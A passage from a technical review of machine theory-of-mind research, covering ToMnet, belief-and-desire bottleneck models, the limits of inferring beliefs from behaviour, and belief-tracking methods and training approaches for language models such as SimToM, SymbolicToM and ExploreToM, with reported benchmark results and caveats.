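- The prediction net uses both vectors and the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next move, which object it will take, and where it will spend its time.

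The researchers trained the network on many agents with different preferences and abilities, then tested it on agents it had never seen. The network's weights had to capture what the agents had in common, while the two vectors had to capture what was specific to each agent. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn quickly about each new case.

According to the reported losses, both vectors improved the network's predictions for new agents. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the network gave to the actual next move was 33% with neither vector, 38% with e_mental alone, 42% with e_char alone and 48% with both. When the researchers replaced e_char with another agent's, the probability fell to 18%, slightly below the 20% for guessing among the five possible moves.

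The false-belief test used agents that could see only two squares in each direction. An agent saw its favourite object but had to go to another spot before it could come back for it. When it reached that spot, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent became much less likely to turn back towards the object's old location if it could see the swap, but its next move did not change if the swap was out of sight. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including every swap, and predicted both patterns correctly, even when its training contained no swaps. However, it did not learn a sharp limit to what the agents could see and predicted that distant swaps would affect them a little.

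The result is an early demonstration that a network can predict behaviour based on a false belief without being programmed with a rule about beliefs. It does not show that the network represents where the agent thinks the object is. A network that ignored changes more than two squares from the agent would also predict the right next move in this test, but it would fail if another agent told the first one about the swap.

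Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to predict agents' beliefs. The agents reported where they believed each object was, as probabilities over the 121 squares and the option "absent", and these reports were used as labels. ToMnet learned to predict the reports from behaviour alone, including reports of false beliefs. But the reports were a separate output of the agents' networks and did not cause their actions, so predicting a report correctly does not necessarily explain why the agent moved.

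The method also needs a lot of data. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's calculation that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. A baby would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to learn this way.

### Belief and desire in the same vector

ToMnet's design does not require it to represent belief and desire in different parts of its vectors. If Dana usually walks past the café, a single number meaning "unlikely to go in" predicts her behaviour as well as two numbers, one for her taste and one for her belief. If the network uses the single number, it has no entry for her belief that a researcher could change to predict what she would do if she learned that the café was open.

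Rabinowitz and colleagues found no structure in the eight-number character vectors of the more complex agents until they added a penalty on how much information the vectors carried. With the penalty, some of the numbers came to represent how far an agent could see and others its favourite object. The vectors also showed that some agents without memory explored by following the wall on their left and others the wall on their right. This partly answers the objection, but how far an agent can see is a lasting trait that affects its beliefs, not a belief about where something is now.

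### A model that must state beliefs and desires

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) force the separation with labels and a bottleneck. Their simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each agent has stable preferences π and a list b of which places it believes are open. Every place is open, so any belief that a place is closed is false. On each trip, an agent picks a category according to its preferences, chooses a place in it that it believes is open, and takes a nearly shortest path there.

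The model receives ten of the agent's past trips, five recent ones and the current path so far. Three small transformers turn these into the vectors z_d, z_r and z_τ. The model then computes

π̂ = softmax(W_d z_d + c_d)

b̂ = σ(W_b [z_d, z_r] + c_b)

goal scores = MLP([π̂, b̂, z_τ])

The W and c terms are learned weights and constants, and the square brackets join vectors end to end. Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one, σ turns each score into a separate probability, and MLP is a small network. Comparing z_d with z_r helps because an agent that used to visit a place often but has stopped may think it is closed. Information from past and recent trips can reach the goal prediction only as 24 preferences and 24 beliefs, but the current path bypasses them.

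Training minimises the sum of the errors for the goal, the desires and the beliefs, with the belief error multiplied by five. The simulator supplies all the labels for training, and the model is not given them at test time. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked destination was correct.

| Method | Known agents, half the path | Known agents, 90% of the path | New agents, half the path | New agents, 90% of the path |
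| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past visits only | 12.3% | 12.3% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Current path only | 28.0% | 51.5% | 26.5% | 50.6% |
| Path and other trips | 31.5% | 47.2% | 28.8% | 45.2% |
| The same, with belief and desire labels | 31.5% | 48.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Labels and bottleneck | 36.3% | 58.5% | 36.1% | 60.4% |
| Inverse planning | 34.8% | 67.7% | 40.4% | 71.3% |

Inverse planning had an advantage over the neural networks because the researchers gave it a good model of how the agents move. The network with the bottleneck did better than the other networks, and it also beat them in seven of eight comparisons on combinations of false beliefs missing from training.

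However, the network with the bottleneck does not reliably outperform the one trained on the same labels without it. When Doering and colleagues repeated the training from five random starting points, the version without the bottleneck was right 25.3% of the time and the version with it 19.6%. In a setting with more false beliefs, the two were about equal, at 30.2% and 30.5%. The researchers therefore do not claim that the bottleneck improves predictions.

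### How well the model reads beliefs

The model's belief output was correct for 76.1% of the places. Always answering "open" would be correct for about 86%, because agents believed that only about 13.5% of places were closed. The model scores lower because its training penalises a missed false belief more heavily than a false alarm.

A better measure is F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the places an agent believes are closed and is usually right when it flags one. The model scored 0.39 on test trips, where 1 is perfect. Doering and colleagues compare this with the score of 0 for always answering "open", but always answering "closed" would score about 0.24. With more false beliefs in the data, the model's F1 rose to 0.52, which the researchers take as a sign that the first score was low largely because there were too few examples. But the score for always answering "closed"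 also rises, to about 0.46, so the model's lead over that strategy shrank.

The goal prediction hardly depended on these beliefs. Removing the belief output and the recent trips changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas removing the desires reduced it substantially. This makes sense when agents are wrong about few places, but it means good predictions of where an agent will go are weak evidence that the model has inferred the agent's beliefs correctly.

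### Changing a belief and predicting again

The bottleneck lets researchers edit a belief or a desire and see how the predicted goal changes. When they replaced an agent's desires halfway along its path with those typical of another category of place, the predicted probability that the agent would go to a place in that category rose by 13.5 to 34.4 percentage points on average. The increase depended on the agents and on how the researchers constructed the new desires.

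Editing beliefs had a much smaller effect. Doering and colleagues marked the agent's actual destination as closed and the other places in its category as open. The probability of the destination fell by only 1.5 percentage points for known agents and 2.4 for new ones. Simulated agents never go to a place they believe is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. Less than half of the lost probability went to the other places in the category, where a simulated agent would usually go instead. When the researchers counted each agent once instead of treating its trips as independent, the fall was clearly significant only for new agents.

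A stricter test made the same edit in the simulator and compared the agent's new destination with the model's prediction. The simulated agent's choice was among the model's top five predictions in 33% to 47% of cases, depending on the setting and the kind of edit. That was better than a shuffled control but far from reliable. In the setting with few false beliefs, marking the original destination as closed raised its probability by 0.1 to 0.2 points instead of lowering it.

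The network has learned to use its belief output, but not according to the rule that generated the data. It can often infer from the current path where the agent is going, and this information bypasses the bottleneck. Joint training may also have distorted the belief output. That output's F1 on the validation data peaked at 0.40 early in training, then fell to 0.33, which Doering and colleagues attribute to a growing emphasis on predicting the goal.

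### What the bottleneck adds

The version without a bottleneck infers beliefs about as well as the version with one, with an F1 of 0.40 compared with 0.39. Without the bottleneck, the belief output is a side branch, like a probe on a language model. Researchers can read it, but changing it cannot affect the predicted goal, because the model predicts the goal directly from the vectors z_d and z_r. With the bottleneck, the model uses the belief output to predict the goal.

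Explicit belief variables therefore give researchers a known place to intervene, so they do not have to search for one with probes and swaps. But such a variable may not mean what its label says. The labels push the output for a place towards what the agent believes about it, but the goal error rewards any use of those 24 numbers that improves the prediction. The weak response to edits suggests both comparing such a variable with the agent's real beliefs and testing whether changing it has the right consequences.

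### Whether behaviour alone can identify a belief

Labels matter partly because observing an agent for longer doesn't always reveal its beliefs. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for the related problem of inferring which action a person prefers. Suppose two possible worlds produce exactly the same observations but have different right answers, a₀ and a₁. A procedure that uses only the observations must give each answer a with the same probability Q(a) in both worlds. Since Q(a₀) + Q(a₁) cannot exceed 1, the procedure is right at most half the time in at least one of the worlds, and more observations of the same kind don't change this limit.

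The same reasoning applies to beliefs. If Dana walks past the café for a hundred days and never learns that it is open, the odds that she wrongly thinks it is closed, rather than dislikes coffee, are still 14 to 24.

Knowing an agent's desires can solve the problem. Suppose a coffee is worth v to Dana, going in costs her c, and she thinks the café is open with probability p. If she always makes the better choice, she goes in when

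p × v > c

An observer who could vary the effort c might find that she stops going in when it reaches 1.5. If a coffee is worth 3 to her, she must think there is a 50% chance that the café is open. If it is worth 6, she must think the chance is 25%. Her behaviour at this café reveals only the product of p and v. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a similar inference for an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. If the agent's utility is known, the point at which it switches treatments reveals its implicit estimates of how well they work.

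An intervention can also distinguish a false belief from a lack of desire. If someone tells Dana that the café is open and she goes in, she probably thought it was closed. If she still walks past, she probably doesn't want coffee. The student's detour to the Lebanese truck was similarly informative because the observer saw him learn something and change his plan. The inference still depended on assuming that he planned sensibly and disliked unnecessary walking.

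Doering and colleagues' model learns how behaviour relates to beliefs from a simulator that provides the agents' beliefs. The relationship it learns may not hold for people whose beliefs and habits are related differently, and the researchers do not claim that behaviour alone identifies beliefs.

### Where belief labels could come from

The most obvious way to find out what people believe is to ask them. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, by Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), connects inverse planning with the way people talk about what others think, so a model could in principle learn from such statements too. But people, like ToMnet's agents, may report beliefs they do not act on.

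*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) provides a way to check. If a report captures everything an agent believes about some fact, then the agent's actions should carry no further information about that fact once the report is known:

Pr(action | report, fact) = Pr(action | report)

Suppose Dana always says there is a 50% chance that the café is open, yet goes in more often on days when it is. She must be acting on information that her report leaves out, perhaps the smell of coffee. The paper proves that if the equation fails, the report cannot be the belief behind the actions, whatever the agent wants. The proof assumes that the agent's choices depend on the facts only through its beliefs and follow a standard model of noisy choice. A report can satisfy the equation and still be wrong, because someone who ignores the café altogether would satisfy it with any report.

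An artificial agent could also use its own beliefs as labels. Cuzzolin's principles for a machine theory of mind include the related idea that a system without evidence about others should simulate them using its own thinking. Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, tested a version of this with a network adapted from ToMnet. Simulated actors search a grid for one of four identical objects and can see only two squares in each direction. The program that plans an actor's moves keeps a probability for each place the target might be. An agent that recorded these probabilities while doing the task itself could learn from them to predict what others believe.

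The researchers trained one network to predict the actor's target and next move, and another to predict those and the actor's beliefs. Over the whole test set, training on beliefs raised accuracy on the target by at most 1.89 percentage points, to 69.45%. The gain was larger in some harder situations, reaching about 7 points when the actor could not yet see the target and 12.83 points when other objects lay in line with a target the actor could see.

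These are the largest gains among many combinations of situation and amount of training, so a typical gain would be smaller. The network predicted the actor's belief and the target's location as separate outputs of the same shared layers, so it did not use the belief prediction to find the target. Bianco and colleagues think the extra task works as regularisation, discouraging the shared layers from memorising the training examples. When the actor can see the target, its belief is the target's location, so the belief label repeats the answer the network is already learning.

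Labels from self-observation are also reliable only if other agents form beliefs in the same way as the observer. The network still predicted targets fairly well for actors that planned less carefully or moved faster, but learning about beliefs generally helped less with the poorer planners. The experiment did not include actors that systematically misunderstood what they saw, for whom the observer's own beliefs would be misleading labels.

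For people, Doering and colleagues suggest using events that change beliefs at a known time. If commuters change their route only after a transport company announces that a station is closed, the change is a sign that they now believe the station is closed. This label is noisy for any one person, who may have changed route for another reason, but it could be useful across many people. Researchers can also use the announcement to test a trained model. Marking the station as closed in the model's belief output should shift its predicted routes in the same way the announcement shifted the real ones.

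## Belief records and training methods for language models

Stories usually specify who was in the room when something happened, so a language model rarely has to infer beliefs from behaviour, as ToMnet did. It has to work out who perceived each event, and then what each person believes as a result. Researchers have tried to help models do this by keeping a record of each character's beliefs outside the model, or by training the model on stories in which the characters' beliefs differ.

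### From what a character saw to what they believe

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested the two steps separately on eight models. They used ToMi, the set of Sally-type stories written from templates, and FANToM, whose conversations continue while some speakers are away. To test perception, they had the models list who perceived each sentence of a story or each remark in a conversation. The models averaged 78.1% accuracy on ToMi and 92.6% on FANToM.

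Jung and colleagues consider this good performance, though at 78.1% the models got more than one sentence in five wrong. Some of those errors may only reflect a convention, such as counting "Ella likes the suit" as perceived by Ella alone because she doesn't tell anyone.

For the second step, the researchers gave the models the story and the correct lists of who perceived what, then asked where a character would look for an object. In a third condition, a program used the correct lists to delete everything the character had not perceived. The table shows accuracy on ToMi for true beliefs, then false ones.

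| Model | Story only | Story and correct lists | Only what the character perceived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.9% / 78.0% | 98.0% / 72.3% | 88.5% / 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% / 90.4% | 85.4% / 86.3% | 66.0% / 99.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89.4% / 27.7% | 97.0% / 38.4% | 98.7% / 98.7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 45.4% / 80.3% | 81.0% / 32.0% | 67.7% / 98.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 74.3% / 59.7% | 89.4% / 60.7% | 75.7% / 97.0% |

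The lists improved every model's answers about true beliefs. On false beliefs, only Claude 3 Sonnet gained more than one percentage point, and Llama-3 70B fell from 80.3% to 32.0%. After the program removed what the character had missed, all five models scored at least 97%. Jung and colleagues conclude that models have weak inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information. The models often answered with the object's real location if it was in the text, even when a list showed that the character had not seen the move.

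When a character had seen all the relevant events, four of the five models did worse with the shortened text than with the lists. These stories contain little to delete, so distraction is an unlikely cause of the errors. The models may have tended to treat characters as ignorant, as o3-mini did on reworded versions of the same stories.

In practice nobody supplies the correct lists, so the researchers' method, PercepToM, has the model write them and then deletes text by string matching. With this method, GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on ToMi's false-belief questions. On FANToM's false-belief questions, GPT-4o improved from 1.7% to 56.6% on a score that requires correct answers to five kinds of question about the same piece of information.

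### Answering from one character's version of the story

In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) had already tried a simpler version, called SimToM, in which the model also does the deleting. They based it on simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by imagining themselves in their position.

In one example, a woman in green fills a cup with steamed whole milk. While she isn't looking, a man in purple replaces the milk with oat milk. She then adds cinnamon, which he doesn't see, and both watch a customer receive the latte. The question is which kind of latte the woman believes the customer got.

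1. The model receives the story and lists the events that the woman knows about. A correct list includes the whole milk, the cinnamon and the customer receiving the drink.
2. In a new prompt, the model receives only this list and the question. The oat milk is no longer in the text, so "whole milk and cinnamon" is simply what happened.

The man's list would include the oat milk but not the cinnamon, so the same procedure would give a plain oat milk latte. Models that answer from the full story often output "oat milk and cinnamon", which is what the customer actually got.

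SimToM raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on false beliefs from 67.3% to 81.0% on ToMi and from 41.0% to 70.5% on BigToM. When both steps were in one prompt instead of two, accuracy was only 58.8% on ToMi and 50.8% on BigToM, perhaps because the full story was still in the prompt when the model answered. When people wrote the lists instead of the model, GPT-3.5 scored 96% on both, so most of SimToM's remaining errors came from the filtering. The rewriting method that Lei and colleagues later used for nested beliefs is a similar filter.

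The gains have not carried over to all newer models. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) found that SimToM lowered the accuracy of all five models they tested on BigToM's belief questions. Qwen3-32B fell from 90.0% to 35.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. This suggests that the procedure went wrong systematically, not that the model could not follow the stories. Jung and colleagues had noted that SimToM's prompts include hints specific to ToMi and BigToM, so its results may depend heavily on the prompts' wording.

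Filtering also works only if the text contains everything the character knows. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about real blog posts, where the model had to add information as well as remove it. One post was about a romantic interest who hadn't replied to a message. GPT-3.5 inferred from a passing mention of studying that the person might be busy with schoolwork, which led to the right answer. In another case, it made up a premise and based a detailed perspective on it.

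### A graph for every chain of people

SimToM starts again with each question. SymbolicToM, which Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, introduced, keeps a running record instead. The record consists of graphs whose nodes are people, objects, containers and rooms, and whose links are relations such as "is in". One graph, G, represents the true state of the world. The others have the form

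B with subscripts p₁, …, pₘ

and represent what p₁ thinks that p₂ thinks, and so on up to pₘ. The user chooses the maximum depth m. For shorter chains, the last name repeats, which doesn't change the meaning. With n characters this gives nᵐ graphs, or 16 for four characters at depth two and 256 at depth four.

For each sentence of the story, the program updates the world graph as follows:

1. A model trained to detect contradictions finds the links that the sentence makes false.
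2. A language model describes the resulting situation ("The celery is in the box"), and another tool turns this into a new link.
3. The program identifies the witnesses W, who are all the characters connected to the new link in the graph, usually because they are in the same room.
4. It deletes the outdated links.

It then updates a belief graph only if p₁, …, pₘ are all in W. Suppose Alice leaves the room, and Bob moves the celery from the basket to the box while Charles watches. W contains Bob and Charles, so their own graphs change, as do the graphs for what each thinks the other thinks. Alice's graph and the graph for what Bob thinks Alice thinks stay the same. If Alice comes back and can see the celery, her graph then links the celery to the box instead of the basket.

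To answer "Where does Bob think Alice will look for the celery?", SymbolicToM selects the graph for Bob and Alice, retrieves the sentences behind its links and gives them to a language model with the question "Where is the celery?" The language model is therefore never given a question about beliefs. Jung and colleagues suspect that this rewording is why SymbolicToM did better than PercepToM on true beliefs. That would also fit the idea that words like "look for" make models answer as if the character is mistaken.

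With SymbolicToM, the average accuracy of GPT-3 on ToMi rose by 38 points to 92%. A smaller version of GPT-3 that the researchers fine-tuned on 6,000 ToMi examples did even better, at 98.5%. The researchers then changed the structure of the stories without adding any new kinds of event:

| Model | Two false-belief episodes in one story | Three active characters | One object, four containers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
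| GPT-4 | 58% | 62% | 97% |
| GPT-4 with SymbolicToM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA-13B | 26% | 36% | 37% |
| LLaMA-13B with SymbolicToM | 78% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on ToMi | 51% | 68% | 32% |

The fine-tuned model had learned the pattern of the original stories much better than a rule about who knows what. SymbolicToM kept working because a person had written that rule into the program. The program was less reliable when the researchers reworded the sentences, because it made more errors in adding and removing links.

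The rule treats everyone in a location as a witness to what happens there. This works for a kitchen but, as the researchers point out, not for a whole country, as in "Anne is in the USA". It also assumes that witnesses know about one another, so it makes the same error about secret observers as Sulc's rounded rule.

### Beliefs that affect one another

The dynamic belief graphs of Chen and colleagues link a person's beliefs to one another, whereas SymbolicToM's graphs link objects to places. The researchers used surveys of people who had lived through wildfires, including the 2019 Kincade fire in California and the 2021 Marshall fire in Colorado. Respondents reported what they had seen or heard at several points, how they reacted, and whether they finally evacuated. They also rated six beliefs: that the fire would damage their home or their neighbourhood, that they might be injured or die,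 and that other people or animals might be injured or die.

The model treats each belief bᵢ as either held or not, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The probability of a combination b is

P(b) = exp[Σ φᵢ(bᵢ) + Σ φᵢⱼ(bᵢ, bⱼ)] / Z

The terms φᵢ represent the evidence for each belief, the terms φᵢⱼ represent how the two beliefs in each pair influence each other, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, a model might have two beliefs, danger to the home and danger to oneself, with no evidence for either and a pair term that adds 1 when both are held. The probability of believing oneself in danger is (1 + e)/(3 + e), or 65%. If someone sees embers near the house and the evidence for danger to the home rises by 2, this probability rises to 72%, although the person has learned nothing new about danger to themselves.

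The system calculates these terms from vectors produced by a language model with fixed weights. For each belief, the model processes the latest observation twice, once assuming the person already held the belief and once assuming they did not. The system mixes the two vectors according to the belief's previous probability, which gives beliefs some persistence. It then combines the six beliefs through attention to predict the person's action, since a mixture of fears may lead to an action that none would cause alone.

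Chen and colleagues trained the system on actions, without using the belief ratings. For each step, training maximises

E[log p(a | b)] − KL(q(b | o, a) ‖ p(b | b_prev, o))

where o is the observation, a the action and b_prev the earlier beliefs. The distribution q estimates the beliefs with hindsight, knowing what the person did, and the first term rewards it for beliefs that explain the action. KL measures how far q is from p, the system's estimate without hindsight. Reducing it teaches the system to form useful beliefs before it has seen the action.

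With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the system correctly predicted 84.4% of immediate reactions, such as seeking information or preparing to leave, and 91.6% of final decisions. The same language model, prompted directly, scored 28.0% and 68.9%. The 68.9% is a weak baseline because its balance score is exactly what a model would get by giving everyone the same answer. FLARE, which uses belief labels, is a better comparison and scored 67.9% and 77.6%.

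The system's estimates of the beliefs themselves were less accurate. Their correlation with people's ratings ranged from 0.18, for the belief that one might die, to 0.41, for damage to the neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues attribute the weakest results partly to people's tendency to underestimate their own risk, which left little variation to predict.

Another experiment shows that actions alone do little to determine what the belief variables mean, since the system can predict behaviour well even when the variables mean roughly the opposite of their labels. The system normally uses the language model's "yes" and "no" vectors to set which end of each variable means that the person holds the belief. Without these vectors, the correlations for all six beliefs became negative, between −0.23 and −0.34, so the system tended to rate a belief as more likely for people who held it less strongly.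 It still predicted 87.0% of immediate reactions and 85.6% of final decisions.

The researchers also tested how changing the trained system's beliefs affected its predictions. Reversing beliefs it was confident about changed 65% of its predictions of immediate reactions, compared with 16% for beliefs near 50%. So the system does use these variables, though reversing a confident belief is also a larger change than reversing one near 50%. The researchers did not compare the new predictions with what people would do if their beliefs changed, a comparison on which Doering and colleagues' model did poorly.

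### Listing everybody's beliefs

A model may answer a question about one character correctly while misrepresenting what everyone else in the story believes. *OmniToM* tests for this by having models list the facts of a story and the beliefs of every character, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. It contains 895 stories and 22,343 facts and beliefs. The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for how well the models' lists matched a reference list.

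| Model | Facts | First-order beliefs | Higher-order beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.1 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 86.1 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 57.4 | 46.0 | 48.4 |

All four models were better at listing facts than beliefs, but beliefs about beliefs were no harder to list than ordinary beliefs. In a separate task, models received the correct list and labelled each item. One of the least accurate labels was whether information was private, shared or public. Accuracy on this label ranged from 56% to 75%, compared with 50% for always giving the most common label. Both results suggest that models have trouble working out which characters have which information.

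The quality of a model's lists often did not match the accuracy of its answers. Gemma-3 27B wrote the second-best lists of nine models but was the least accurate on ordinary questions about the same stories. In other cases, a model answered every question correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was away. Such an error doesn't prove that the wrong belief was active when the model answered, because the model wrote the list separately. A model may also leave a belief off its list that it could state if asked.

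The exact scores should also be treated with caution, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 judged whether items matched. On 21 stories annotated by people, Claude scored only 72.9. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points but left the ranking nearly the same.

### Stories designed to defeat a model

If models are poor at tracking who knows what, more training examples might help. Natural text provides few, since most texts don't depend on differences between people's beliefs. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore built ExploreToM to generate large numbers of stories.

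A program defines each action, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone about a change, by how it alters the world and everyone's beliefs. Many different events can share a definition. Poisoning an apple can be defined in the same way as moving it into a closed fridge, because people who weren't there can't notice either change by looking. Peeling the apple needs a different definition because anyone can see the result. Characters can also watch in secret or be distracted without others noticing, which SymbolicToM's rule can't handle. The program calculates the answers to all questions, and a human annotator agreed with 99 of 100 answers.

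To find hard stories, ExploreToM uses A* search, a standard method for exploring many possible paths. It builds stories a few actions at a time and favours partial stories s with a low value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the target model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and h(s) estimates how hard it will be to finish the story with the required number of people, rooms and important actions. The search therefore moves towards stories about which the model answers questions incorrectly.

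The best-known results are accuracies of 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Each is the model's lowest score across 18 types of story, and the search had chosen the stories because that model got them wrong. In a broader sample that also included second-order questions, GPT-4o scored 61% on stories generated to make it fail and 68% on those generated to make Llama fail. The low scores show that stories the models get wrong are easy to find, but not that the models fail most stories about beliefs.

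Many of the failures were on questions that only required the model to keep track of the world. About half of the questions were of this kind, with the same answer for every character. GPT-4o answered 37% of them correctly, compared with 58% of the questions whose answer depended on the character. Llama answered 31% and 49% correctly. Tang and colleagues' models made similar mistakes in tasks with boxes and no agents. A model that has lost track of the apple can't reliably say who knows where it is.

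### What training on these stories changed

Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 79,700 questions about ExploreToM stories, leaving out those with secret witnesses, and tested it on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69% | 67% |

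The largest gains were on the benchmarks most like the training stories. In ToMi, characters only enter, leave and move objects, all of which ExploreToM includes, and Hi-ToM adds little more. Training did not improve results on FANToM, which consists of long conversations. Sclar and colleagues suspect this is because FANToM's texts can exceed 1,000 tokens, while the training texts had at most 300. Training on longer texts would test this explanation.

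At least 78% of randomly generated stories contained no question whose answer depended on the character, but high accuracy on ToMi required training on many stories that contained such questions. This may partly explain why models learn so little about differing beliefs from ordinary text.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to imitate. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports large gains from it. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 84.5% on Hi-ToM, compared with 69.0% for GPT-4o. Scores also improved on ToMi and on ExploreToM stories, including longer and more detailed ones. The models improved on fourth-order questions even though training had stopped at third-order ones, and one with 0.5 billion parameters went from 23.8% to 85.8%.

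That last figure looks less impressive because shortcuts give the right answer to most of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions. The small model may have learned those shortcuts instead of how to follow four people's beliefs. Separate scores for the questions on which the shortcuts fail would help show which it learned.

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) supports the more sceptical reading. The study also used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check, but focused more on transfer. The small model mastered the tasks it was trained on, yet its skill did not carry over even to new task formats within the same data. The two studies are compatible if models can extend a familiar kind of story by one more character but have not learned a rule that works when the task changes.

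Broader training may transfer better. *ZenGen* (2026) combines fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning scored against written criteria, and a form of distillation in which a model learns from feedback on its own answers. The trained models outperformed their base models across five benchmarks of social reasoning, and the 27-billion-parameter version had the highest average score of all the models compared. These benchmarks cover much more than beliefs, including emotions and social norms, so the average can rise without any improvement in belief tracking.

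### Records or learning

An external record has advantages that training can't guarantee. Anyone can inspect what SymbolicToM has stored for Alice and trace a wrong answer to the sentence that caused it. The graphs are also stored separately, so editing Bob's beliefs doesn't alter Alice's. A trained network might confuse the two characters' beliefs in a new situation without any visible sign.

A belief record works only if something fills it in correctly. Sclar and colleagues' earlier study includes a ToMi story in which Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object. When the object was a hat and its new container a box, 80% of people gave the official answer, that Ethan thinks the hat is still in the basket. When it was an apple and a pantry, only 20% did, probably because a pantry is likely to be in the kitchen, where Ethan would see the apple. The story doesn't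 state where the pantry is, so a program that uses only stated locations would miss this, but a model that has learned from ordinary text could infer it.

Lies can change beliefs without changing the world. If Bob falsely tells Alice that the celery is in the drawer, she will believe it if she trusts him. A belief record therefore has to store the claim, who heard it and whom each listener trusts. SimToM instead keeps Bob's remark in Alice's version of the story and relies on the language model to infer whether she believes it, which is more flexible than storing trust in a record but harder to check.

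The most promising designs divide the work between a language model and a program. In PercepToM, the model lists who perceived what, which may require common sense, and the program then deletes whatever a character didn't perceive. Such designs are limited by the model's judgement, but people can check the list before the program uses it. *ZenGen* also includes Actio, a system that gives a model with fixed weights a record of mental states, procedural advice, past experience and social knowledge. Actio improved results for 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but because it provides four kinds of support, the result doesn't isolate the record's contribution.

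### What changes inside the model

SimToM, PercepToM and SymbolicToM change only what the language model reads. In SimToM's second step, the text contains only the woman's version of events, so the model no longer has to distinguish her belief from the fact that the cup contains oat milk. Its answers improve because the prompt has removed this conflict, but it handles conflicts in other texts as before. The belief graphs of Chen and colleagues are also separate from the language model, whose weights are fixed. Editing the graphs changes the predicted action but not the language model.

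Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model's weights, but better scores can't show which computation has improved. After training on ExploreToM, a model might represent each character's beliefs more accurately, keep better track of objects, or just get better at choosing between an object's old and new locations. Better probe results would not identify the improved computation either, as the results from Bortoletto and colleagues' instruction-tuned models showed. Wang and colleagues acted directly on the activations by amplifying belief heads, but those heads may not be specific to belief.

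The ExploreToM model was fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which did poorly on the CausalToM stories that state who can see whom. If the fine-tuned model does much better on them, researchers could use interchange interventions to look for a visibility lookback that the original lacks. The stories would need a third character whom Bob can't see, to rule out the simpler explanation that the two-character stories allow.
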